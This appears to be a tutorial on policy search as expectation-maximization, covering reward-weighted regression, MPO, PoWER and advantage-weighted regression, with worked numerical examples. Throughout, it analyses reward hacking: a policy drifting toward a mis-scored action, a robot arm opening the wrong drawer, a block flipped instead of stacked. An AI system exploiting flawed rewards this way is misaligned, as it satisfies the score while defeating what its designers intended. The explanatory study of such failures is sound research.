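# Policy search as expectation-maximization: reward-weighted regression, relative entropy policy search, MPO and sampling-based planners

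## Rewards, policies and divergence: the background

Policy search is the part of reinforcement learning that improves a decision rule by adjusting it directly. One family of policy-search methods, whose earliest members date from the late 1990s, repeats a short loop. The current rule acts many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The method scores each attempt and gives it a weight that increases with its score. It then fits the next rule to the weighted attempts, so that the new rule copies good attempts more often than poor ones.

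Reward-weighted regression, relative entropy policy search and maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) use this loop to train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Model predictive path integral control and the cross-entropy method use it to plan, searching for a good sequence of actions just before a machine has to move. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that a large share of reinforcement-learning algorithms tilt behaviour toward higher-valued actions in the same way, although the derivations of the methods above look quite different. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping a walking robot off obstacles, shows that the two planners perform the same fit with different weights. The loop is an instance of expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm from statistics, so its halves are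 called the E-step (reweighting the samples) and the M-step (fitting the policy to them).

The methods differ in how they turn a score into a weight and in how far they let the policy move in one round. Both choices matter most when the score is wrong, and in practice scores usually contain some errors.

### States, actions and returns

Take a robot arm with the instruction to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, a task that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used to study faulty rewards. The state s is the situation at one moment: the joint angles, the position of the gripper, how far each drawer stands open. An action a is a command to the motors. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each command in each state. Running the policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and its probability is a product:

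p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

Learning can touch only the π factors. The others belong to the cabinet, the arm and the laws of motion.

The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and for 0.84 after 17, so reaching it sooner is slightly better (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

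A single return depends on both the policy's actions and chance, since the same pull on the same handle may slip one time and hold the next. Two expected values average out the chance. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The state-value V(s) is the expected return when the policy also picks the first action, so it is the average of Q(s, a) weighted by π(a|s). Suppose that, with the gripper at the handle, the policy grasps with probability 0.8 and pushes with probability 0.2, and that Q is 0.9 for grasping and 0.1 for pushing. Then V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the expected return from grasping is 0.16 above the policy's average.

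Some methods in the family weight whole trajectories by their returns, and others weight single actions by Q. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses Q because a learned estimate of it varies less than sampled returns do. However, the estimate may be inaccurate, which adds a second source of error.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the score that the algorithm optimizes. They differ because the designer's preferences are too complex to codify exactly (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*), so the agent works from an approximation that somebody wrote by hand or fitted to human choices. The reward error of a behaviour is its proxy reward minus its true reward.

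Hand-written rewards fail when the formula gives high reward for something other than what the designer wanted. DeepMind (2020) cited the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face and was much easier than stacking.

Learned rewards fail in less obvious ways. The usual method is to show people pairs of trajectories, train a neural network to predict which one they prefer, and take the reward from the network. The human judgements may be noisy or inconsistent, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, and the network has to extrapolate to behaviour that nobody judged. Other reward models grade an attempt from camera images and an instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) documents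 mistakes by one of these, Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel at the end.

In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues scored attempts with a reward model called Robometer, which made a systematic error. Its scores depended on whether a drawer had opened, but barely on which one. Successful attempts averaged 0.64, and attempts that opened a different drawer averaged 0.61. The mean over all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved nothing visible and scored low.

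Errors in a reward are not always harmful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified only when it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs, so a proxy that doubled every true reward would not be misspecified, despite its large errors. The size of the score still matters for the methods treated here, because their weights depend on it.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes how, in language-model training, the true reward usually rises at first, then stalls or declines once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point. Observing this requires a stand-in for the true reward that is not used in training. Aouad and colleagues used a much larger reward model, while Luo and colleagues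 read the positions of the drawers from the simulator.

Harm can begin before overoptimization does. When Luo and colleagues trained a policy against Robometer, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the noise. If success is the true reward, the true reward never fell, and someone watching only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

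### KL divergence and its two directions

To limit how far a round moves the policy, one needs a measure of the move. Most of these methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p over the same outcomes,

KL(q || p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is the average, under q, of the logarithm of q/p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. If p is the old policy and q the new one, KL(q || p) measures how far q has moved from p, and a KL budget is the largest such move that an update may make.

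The order of the arguments matters. Let the old policy p choose its habitual action with probability 0.99 and a rare one with probability 0.01, and let the new policy q split evenly between them:

KL(q || p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats

KL(p || q) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats

If the rare action instead starts with probability 0.0001, KL(q || p) rises to 3.91, and it grows without bound as that probability shrinks. KL(p || q) moves only to 0.69 and can never exceed log 2. KL(q || p) averages the log ratio under q, where the rare action has probability one half, so that action's large log ratio dominates the sum. KL(p || q) averages under p, where the rare action has almost no weight.

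The comparison reverses when the new policy drops an action. If the old policy p splits evenly between two actions and the new policy q drops one of them, KL(q || p) is 0.69 nats, while KL(p || q) is infinite. So KL(q || p) penalizes the new policy for moving onto actions that the old one almost never took, and KL(p || q) penalizes it for giving up actions that the old one used. The difference matters when a faulty reward inflates the score of the rare action. A budget of 0.64 nats on KL(p || q) lets the new policy take that action half the time, but the same budget on KL(q || p) is far too small to allow this. MPO uses both kinds of limit, one in the E-step and one in the M-step.

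### Weighted maximum likelihood

Fitting a policy to weighted samples is also a matter of KL divergence, with a different argument left free. Here q is a fixed target, the reweighted version of the old policy p, and the task is to find the policy π closest to it in the sense of KL(q || π). This divergence equals the average under q of log q minus the average under q of log π, and only the second part depends on π. The samples came from p, so each one needs the weight w = q/p to stand in for a draw from q. The fit therefore chooses π to maximize

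Σ wᵢ log π(xᵢ),

that is, to make the weighted samples as probable as possible. This is weighted maximum likelihood.

With a handful of discrete actions the solution needs no optimizer. Each action's new probability is its share of the total weight.

For a bell curve (a Gaussian), the solution is a weighted average. *Policy Search for Model Predictive Control with Application to Agile Drone Flight* (2021) sets the derivative to zero, which gives Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ as the new mean and the weighted average of squared distances from it as the new variance. If the arm tried pulls of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres with weights of 1, 2 and 5, the new mean is (10 + 40 + 150)/8 = 25, against 20 without weights, and the variance falls from 66.7 to 50. The next pulls will cluster more tightly around 25, leaving less variety to learn from. Shirwatkar and colleagues add a bonus for spread to their planner to stop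 the search narrowing too early. Their derivation also shows that the formulas hold for any non-negative weights that average to one. Path integral control uses weights that grow exponentially with the return. The cross-entropy method weights an elite set of top-scoring samples equally and ignores the rest.

If a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and the best commands are 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, a single bell curve fitted by weighted maximum likelihood centres on zero degrees and steers the robot into the obstacle. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, trace this to the direction of the divergence. Minimizing the "forward" divergence, KL(q || π), forces π to cover everything that q covers, even if that puts probability on poor actions in between. Minimizing the "reverse" divergence, KL(π || q), allows π to concentrate on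 one side.

They prove stronger improvement guarantees for the reverse direction and construct a case in which reducing the forward divergence makes the policy worse. In their experiments, the difference between the two directions was smaller than the theory might suggest. On simple continuous tasks, using the forward direction led to more exploration and a worse final policy. They found no significant difference with discrete actions or on a suite of benchmarks. They suspect that the action-values in those benchmarks mostly have a single peak, in which case the two directions would produce similar policies.

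### The running example

A problem with one state and a single choice among four actions, A, B, C and D, is enough to compare the methods. Because there is only one choice, the return and Q both equal the reward. For example, A, B and C could be opening the middle drawer slightly, halfway and fully, and D could be a rare mistake with the wrong drawer that happens to earn a very high reward.

| Action | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Reward error |
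|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.19 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The starting policy has an expected true reward of 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.67 and an expected proxy reward of 1.73. The gap is only 0.06, and the proxy is exactly right on 99 samples in 100, so the proxy would look excellent if tested on the starting policy's own behaviour. Robometer had a milder version of this problem. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

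D is a worse error than the wrong drawer was because its proxy reward is higher than the best action's. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies this as the classic setup for reward hacking. The same paper describes a subtler case, in which the bad output scores above the starting average but below the best output. If D had a proxy reward of 2.5, it would fit this case, and the policy could stall near D on its way to C.

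Overoptimization is easy to reproduce by hand. The two later policies below are only a numerical illustration and do not come from any particular algorithm.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Moderate shift | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 2.15 | 0.29 |
| Large shift | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.30 | 1.30 | 1.94 |

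As in the drawer experiment, the moderate shift improves the policy's true reward while making D five times as common. The large shift more than doubles the proxy reward but leaves the true reward lower than at the start. The best possible policy, always choosing C, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.19) = 1.66 nats from the initial policy. Always choosing D has a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats. A budget on KL(q || p) between these two values permits the first policy and rules out the second, but it cannot steer the policy toward C.

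A batch of 100 draws from the starting policy misses D with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, and a fit by shares of weight then gives D zero probability. If D does appear, it is most often as a single sample, and its new probability depends on how much weight a score of 6 gets relative to scores of 1, 2 and 3.

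## How maximizing reward becomes expectation-maximization

The simplest weight for a sample is its reward. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes a neural network that learns this way. Each connection is a switch that closes with its own probability p. A trial sets all the switches at random, runs the network and returns a reward of zero or more. After many trials, each switch's new probability is the share of the total reward received on trials when it was closed. If a switch closes on one trial in ten but those trials yield nine tenths of the total reward, p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in a single update.

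Hinton called this the relative payoff procedure and compared it with natural selection, where the new frequency of a gene variant is its share of the survivors. He wrote that he knew of "no proof that it hill-climbs in expected reinforcement", although in practice it always worked. A more cautious version, which changes p slightly after each trial, was easier to justify because it approximates gradient ascent. Eight years later, *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) supplied the proof for the large jumps by mapping the procedure onto a form of expectation-maximization (EM).

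### Expectation-maximization with a hidden variable

EM fits a model to data when part of what produced the data is missing. Suppose we have the heights of adults from two populations, but not the labels showing which population each person came from. We could compute each population's average and spread if we had the labels, and we could use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each person's label if we had the averages and spreads. EM starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. The E-step computes the label probabilities, and the M-step uses them as weights to re-estimate the averages and spreads. Each cycle makes the recorded heights at least as probable as before.

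To apply this to policy search, we assume that every trajectory ends in either success or failure, and that a higher return makes success more likely. Success is the observation, and the trajectory that produced it is the hidden variable.

| | Heights | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The list of heights | Success |
| Hidden | Each person's population | The trajectory |
| Parameters | Averages and spreads | The policy |
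| E-step | Compute label probabilities | Reweight trajectories by reward |
| M-step | Refit the two populations | Refit the policy |

The data set contains a single observation, success, which the algorithm assumes instead of collecting. The algorithm then works backwards to infer, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues phrase it, which actions were most likely taken, given success in the future.

The return can set the probability of success in more than one way. Vlassis and Toussaint (2009), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning*, scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and read each reward as a probability. In the running example, dividing the proxy rewards by 6 gives success probabilities of 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B, 1/2 for C and 1 for D. The starting policy then succeeds with probability 1.73/6 = 0.288. Since this is the expected reward divided by a constant, making success as probable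 as possible is the same as maximizing expected reward. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each action given success:

- A: 0.50 × (1/6) / 0.288 = 0.289
- B: 0.30 × (1/3) / 0.288 = 0.347
- C: 0.19 × (1/2) / 0.288 = 0.329
- D: 0.01 × 1 / 0.288 = 0.035

These are also the actions' shares of the total reward, so the relative payoff update is Bayes' rule applied to an imagined success.

Vlassis and Toussaint extend the idea to discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. They draw a random stopping time T with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, run the policy until then, and let only the reward at that moment set the probability of success. The overall probability of success is then exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return. This sampling method uses only the last reward of each trajectory, so they also derive an equivalent model that uses all the rewards.

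Returns can be negative, for example when the reward penalizes a robot's energy use, and a negative number cannot be a probability. Many methods therefore make the probability of success proportional to exp(R/η), where R is the return and η the temperature. EM then increases the expected value of exp(R/η), which differs from the expected return.

### The lower bound

Let p be the distribution over trajectories under the current policy, and let q be any other distribution over the same trajectories. The quantity to increase is the logarithm of the average of exp(R/η) under p. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

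log E_p[exp(R/η)] = log Σ q(τ) × p(τ) exp(R(τ)/η) / q(τ)

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average under q. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log E_p[exp(R/η)] ≥ Σ q(τ) log( p(τ) exp(R(τ)/η) / q(τ) ) = E_q[R/η] − KL(q || p).

The bound increases with the expected return under q and decreases as q diverges from p. Multiplying the bound by η expresses it in units of return, so each nat of divergence lowers it by η units.

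The best q follows without calculus. Write Z for E_p[exp(R/η)] and define the exponential tilt of p as

q*(τ) = p(τ) exp(R(τ)/η) / Z.

Substituting Z q*(τ) for p(τ) exp(R(τ)/η) in the sum turns the bound into log Z − KL(q || q*). Since a KL divergence is never negative, the bound is highest at q = q*, where it equals log Z. The E-step sets q to q*.

In the running example with η = 2, log Z is 0.99. The table compares the bound for the tilt and for the three policies introduced earlier.

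| q | Proxy reward | Proxy reward / 2 | KL from start (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Moderate shift | 2.45 | 1.23 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Exponential tilt | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Large shift | 4.30 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 0.21 |

The tilt gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.306, 0.303, 0.316 and 0.075. The large shift has by far the highest proxy reward, but at this temperature its 1.94-nat penalty outweighs the extra reward.

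### Refitting the policy

The M-step holds q fixed and changes the policy. Only the KL term of the bound depends on the policy, and lowering KL(q || p) means raising the average of log p(τ) under q. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities along a trajectory into a sum:

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Only the π terms depend on the policy's parameters, so the M-step is weighted maximum likelihood on the actions. The dynamics also cancel from the weights, since q*(τ)/p(τ) = exp(R(τ)/η)/Z. A robot can therefore run both steps from recorded trials and their returns, without a model of the dynamics.

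The tilt reweights whole trajectories, including those that had high reward by luck. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this by requiring q to keep the true transition probabilities, so q and p can differ only in their action probabilities. The divergence between the two trajectory distributions is then the sum over time steps of the divergence between q(a|s) and π(a|s).

### Why a cycle cannot lower the objective

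Write G(θ) for log E_p[exp(R/η)] when the policy has parameters θ, and F(q, θ) for the lower bound. One cycle takes θ to θ′, and three facts link the old value to the new one:

1. After the E-step the bound is exact, so G(θ) = F(q*, θ).
2. The M-step does not lower the bound, so F(q*, θ′) ≥ F(q*, θ).
3. The bound holds for every policy, so G(θ′) ≥ F(q*, θ′).

Together they give G(θ′) ≥ G(θ). The argument also works with R in place of exp(R/η), provided R is never negative, and G is then the logarithm of the expected reward. The M-step doesn't have to find the best policy, because any improvement in the bound is enough to raise G.

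These three lines don't limit the distance between θ and θ′, which is why Hinton's switches can jump. A gradient gives only the slope at the current parameters, so a long step along it may overshoot. The lower bound touches the objective at the current parameters and lies at or below it everywhere else. Any θ′ that raises the bound therefore also raises the objective, however far it is from θ. When the M-step can copy q* exactly, the gain in G is at least KL(q* || p), so a larger move comes with a larger guaranteed gain.

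Dayan and Hinton proved this for the relative payoff procedure. Under their conditions, the mean return rises even when the parameters change a lot. Their paper covers only immediate rewards, where a single choice receives a single score. *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics* (Kober and Peters, 2011) extended the bound to whole trajectories.

The guarantee assumes exact averages and can fail with small batches. Ten draws from the running example's starting policy miss C, the best action, with probability 0.81¹⁰, about 0.12. If that happens, C's probability drops to zero and stays there. In a small test problem with noisy actions, Vlassis and Toussaint's algorithm reached the best policy in all five runs with 50 trajectories per round, but often stopped at a worse one with 10. Even with exact averages, EM may converge to a local optimum when the policy is restricted.

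MPO has a weaker guarantee. Its E-step improves the action choice for one time step while treating the value of later behaviour as fixed, so it does not fully maximize the bound. Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that alternating the two steps does not lower the bound, but their proof requires the M-step to be a sufficiently small gradient step.

The guarantee also applies only to the reward that the algorithm receives. Repeating the relative payoff update on the running example, with exact averages, gives:

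| Round | Probability of D | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 3.30 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 3.98 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 4.66 | 1.18 |

The proxy reward rises in every round, as the theorem guarantees, but this does not prevent overoptimization. The true reward peaks in round 2, returns to its starting value in round 4, and approaches zero as the policy converges on D.

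### The link to policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters and take a small step uphill. Kober and Peters showed that they come from the same bound. With the return itself as the weight, the part of the bound that depends on the new parameters θ′ is proportional to

L(θ′) = E_p[ R(τ) log p(τ; θ′) ],

where the average runs over trajectories from the old policy. Differentiating gives the average of R(τ) times the gradient of log p(τ; θ′). At θ′ = θ this is exactly the gradient of the expected return, because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. It is the estimator known as REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods.

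Kober and Peters then derive three kinds of update from L. A small step along the gradient of L is an ordinary policy gradient update. Limiting the KL divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions gives the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in behaviour instead of the change in parameters. Setting the gradient of L to zero and solving for θ′ gives the EM update. This equation has a closed-form solution for Gaussian policies and others in the exponential family, and reward-weighted regression is one example. EM therefore needs no learning rate, which Kober and Peters describe as hard to tune in control problems and essential for good performance.

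For one of Hinton's switches, the relation takes a line of algebra. If J is the expected reward, the relative payoff update equals

new p = p + ( p(1 − p) / J ) × ∂J/∂p.

The EM update is a gradient step with a step size that adjusts to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the gradient by ten but also divides the step size by ten, so p changes by the same amount. With a fixed learning rate, the step would be ten times as long.

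Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a more general version. To first order, the EM update is the gradient divided by an estimate of the objective's curvature, as in the Gauss-Newton method from numerical optimization. The estimate weights each action by its value Q, so the update makes smaller changes to behaviour that currently earns a lot. EM automatically uses a step size of 1, which is convenient but not always best. Their method leaves the step size free, and near a suitable local optimum it converges with any fixed step size between 0 and 2. It did significantly better than EM and the natural gradient on a range of control tasks.

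They also drew what they called a negative conclusion. When the M-step has no closed-form solution, the usual fallback is to improve L by a gradient step, but this is just ordinary gradient ascent on the expected return, so it needs a learning rate again. This applies to large neural networks, whose M-step has no closed-form solution.

*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) treats a language model's chain of reasoning as the hidden variable and proves the same monotonic-improvement theorem. In practice, though, the M-step is a series of gradient updates. The algorithm also rescales the rewards and subtracts the batch average, which gives below-average answers negative weights, so the weights no longer describe a distribution q.

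Xu compared this algorithm with GRPO, a common training method that corrects for the difference between the old and new policies and clips large corrections. Xu's algorithm scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four base models and two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO failed to learn at all in one of the seven, and the margin in the other six was between 0.005 and 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results support the simpler update, but they don't test the theorem, because the algorithm doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

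An EM method can perform poorly even though it needs no learning rate. An earlier conference paper by Kober and Peters, also called *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, compared five methods on two simulated movement tasks. Their own EM method, PoWER, learned fastest, while an episodic form of reward-weighted regression, also an EM method, came last. These two EM methods maximize the same bound but explore differently. Reward-weighted regression adds fresh noise to the action at every time step, which tends to average out over a movement, whereas PoWER perturbs the policy's parameters.

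### Two ways to fit a restricted policy

With four discrete actions, the new policy can equal q* exactly. A bell curve usually cannot, so the direction of the divergence matters again. *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations* (Neumann, 2011) compares the two directions. The standard M-step minimizes the forward divergence, KL(q || π), which gives a fitted bell curve the same mean and variance as q (moment matching). Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(π || q), tends to concentrate the policy around a peak, or mode, of q (mode-seeking).

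For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, let q put half its probability on a bell curve centred 20 degrees to the left and half on one centred 20 degrees to the right, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Suppose any command within 10 degrees of straight ahead hits the obstacle. Commands drawn from q then hit it about 2% of the time. The moment-matching fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20.6 degrees, so commands drawn from it hit the obstacle 37% of the time.

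The wide curve is still the better fit by the measure that the standard M-step uses, KL(q || π). Its divergence is 0.72 nats, against 15.3 for a bell curve that covers only the right-hand peak and so gives almost no probability to half of q. The reverse divergence, KL(π || q), is lower for the right-hand curve, at 0.69 nats against 2.1 for the wide one. The right-hand curve also hits the obstacle only 2% of the time.

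In Neumann's version, q is Gaussian from the start, so the mode-seeking projection happens in the E-step and the M-step copies q into the policy. Neumann calls the resulting policies "cost-averse", because they avoid repeating bad experience, and moment-matching policies "reward-attracted", because they are fitted to reproduce everything that scored well.

In one test, a simulated cannon had to hit targets up to 10 metres away in varying wind. Several combinations of angle and speed reach the same target, so the reward has several peaks. The mode-seeking policy missed by 0.08 metres on average and the moment-matching policy by 0.26. The gap was smaller on a simulated humanoid that had to keep its balance after a push, where the mode-seeking policy's final score was −51.2 and the moment-matching policy's was −62.1.

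This difference is larger than the one Chan and colleagues found on standard benchmarks, probably because Neumann chose problems with several distinct solutions. Neumann noted that the two projections nearly agree when the target has a single, concave peak.

The mode-seeking fit also has drawbacks. It may settle on the lower of two peaks, although Neumann did not observe this. It also has no closed-form solution, whereas the moment-matching fit of a bell curve is a weighted average. A single trial of the balancing task took ten hours with the full method and 90 minutes with a simplified one. MPO keeps the moment-matching fit in its M-step and adds a limit on how far the policy may move.

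## Reward-weighted regression

When the policy is Gaussian, the M-step becomes a weighted linear regression, which can be solved while a robot is moving. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used this regression to adapt Dayan and Hinton's method to robot arms.

In operational space control, the designer specifies how the hand should accelerate, and the controller finds commands for the joints that produce this acceleration. Most arms have more joints than the task needs, so infinitely many commands produce the same hand movement. The controller should pick the one closest to a default command that pulls the arm towards a resting posture. The standard formula needs an accurate physical model of the arm, and small errors in it can make the arm unstable. Peters and Schaal learned the commands from trials instead.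 Each command earns its reward immediately, so there are no later rewards to account for.

### The regression

The policy is a = θᵀφ(s) + noise, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state, θ holds the parameters and the noise has variance σ². Suppose the robot has tried commands aᵢ in states sᵢ, and each trial has a weight wᵢ. Weighted maximum likelihood then minimizes Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − θᵀφ(sᵢ))², and the solution is

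θ = (ΦᵀWΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀWY.

The rows of Φ are the features of the visited states, Y holds the commands, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. If all the weights were equal, the robot would learn to copy its own average behaviour. The new σ² is the weighted average of the squared errors.

The rewards in this problem are negative because they penalize effort. Peters and Schaal therefore turned each cost c into a positive weight, τ exp(−τc), and refitted τ in every round as the reciprocal of the weighted average cost. As the commands improve, τ rises and the weights separate good commands from bad ones more sharply. In a one-dimensional test, learning was four times as fast with this adaptive τ as with a fixed one.

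The average of two joint commands that work in different postures may work in neither posture. Within a small region of postures and speeds, however, the average of two valid commands is also valid, so Peters and Schaal fitted a separate linear controller in each region.

Learning started from random movements. A simulated three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of real-time training, with commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A simulated seven-joint arm followed the path almost as well after about six hours of training, but its commands were further from the optimum.

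### PoWER and the ball in the cup

Kober and Peters extended the method to whole movements with PoWER (policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns). Fresh noise at every time step averages out over a movement, and it strains a real robot because motors cannot follow sudden jumps in the command. PoWER instead perturbs the parameters, so the command is (θ + ε)ᵀφ(s, t). When only one feature is active at a time, each parameter moves by the average of its perturbations, weighted by the reward that followed each one. To reduce the number of new trials needed, PoWER also reuses the best old ones, keeping roughly as many as there are parameters.

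Kober and Peters' hardest test was the children's game ball-in-a-cup, in which a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the player must swing it up and catch it. The policy had 31 parameters for each of the robot arm's seven joints, 217 in total, and the string was 40 centimetres long. After a person had guided the arm through the movement once, the robot repeated it, but the ball missed the cup by several centimetres. With PoWER, the robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 trials, succeeded regularly after about 75 and caught it every time after 100. Kober and Peters estimate that nine-year-olds need about 35 trials for a first catch but do not become as consistent.

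The reward was exp(−100d²), where d is the horizontal distance between the ball and the centre of the cup as the ball passes the rim on its way down. If the ball never did so, the reward was zero. Without the requirement that the ball be moving down, the robot could have earned close to the maximum reward by hitting the bottom of the cup from below. In a related task, placing a ball in a cup on the floor of a simulated scene, a reward based on a single distance often led the robot to hit the cup from the side. Kober and Peters replaced the single distance with the sum of the distances to the top, centre and bottom of the cup.

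### Advantage-weighted regression

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to deep neural networks. In each round, one regression trains a network to predict V(s), and another fits the policy to past actions with weights exp((R − V(s))/η), where R is the return that followed the action. R − V(s) estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average. The data come from a buffer of recent trials by several past policies, so each batch can be used more than once. Peng and colleagues kept the temperature η fixed and capped the largest weights, which could otherwise destabilize training.

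Subtracting V(s) matters because a network shares its parameters between states. Without the subtraction, states with high returns would dominate the fit, even where the choice of action made little difference. If each state had its own policy, the subtraction would change nothing, because it multiplies the weights of all actions in a state by the same factor. Peng and colleagues found that the subtraction gave a large improvement over plain reward-weighted regression. Their method was competitive with established algorithms on standard simulated control tasks. When learning from a fixed data set without new trials, it did better than most methods that reuse old data.

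### The update in closed form

With raw returns as weights and a separate policy for each state, the result of the regression has a simple formula. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive it as follows. In a given state, averaging over chance turns each action's returns into Q(s, a), so the new policy π′ maximizes

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) log π′(a|s).

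The best π′ gives each action its share of the total weight, and the weights π(a|s)Q(s, a) add up to V(s), so

π′(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

An action that is 20% better than the policy's average therefore becomes 20% more likely.

To see how much this helps, suppose the agent uses π′ for one action and the old policy afterwards. The expected return is Σ π′Q = E[Q²]/V, where the average is over the old policy's actions. Since E[Q²] = V² + Var(Q), the expected return is

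V + Var(Q)/V.

A variance cannot be negative, so using π′ for the first action never lowers the expected return. This holds in every state, so using π′ for later actions cannot lower it either. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better in states where the old one gave positive probability to actions of different value. If all the actions are equally good, or the old policy always picks the same one, the policy does not change.

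In the running example, the variance of the proxy reward under the starting policy is 0.777, so the first round raises the expected proxy reward by 0.777/1.73 = 0.45. D accounts for almost a quarter of that variance, although the policy chooses it only 1% of the time.

The true reward follows a similar formula. In a one-step problem it changes by Cov(proxy, true)/V, the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy divided by the expected proxy reward. It rises as long as actions with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher true rewards. Here are the same five rounds of relative payoff updates as before, now with all four actions and the relative change that the next round will bring:

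| Round | A | B | C | D | True reward | Next change in proxy reward | Next change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.67 | +26% | +18% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.97 | +24% | +8% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.13 | +22% | −5% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.03 | +21% | −18% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 1.67 | +17% | −29% |
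| 5 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.18 | +12% | −38% |

At first, the policy's choices vary mostly among A, B and C, where the proxy is correct. By round 2, A is rare and D accounts for one choice in ten, so the contrast between C and D begins to dominate and the covariance turns negative.

### Convergence to the best policy

Steady improvement could still end at a mediocre policy. Štrupl and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen under certain conditions:

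- All rewards are strictly positive.
- The policy stores separate probabilities for each state, with no function approximation, and the algorithm knows Q exactly.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability in every state.
- The states and actions form bounded sets, and small changes in either have small effects on rewards and transitions.

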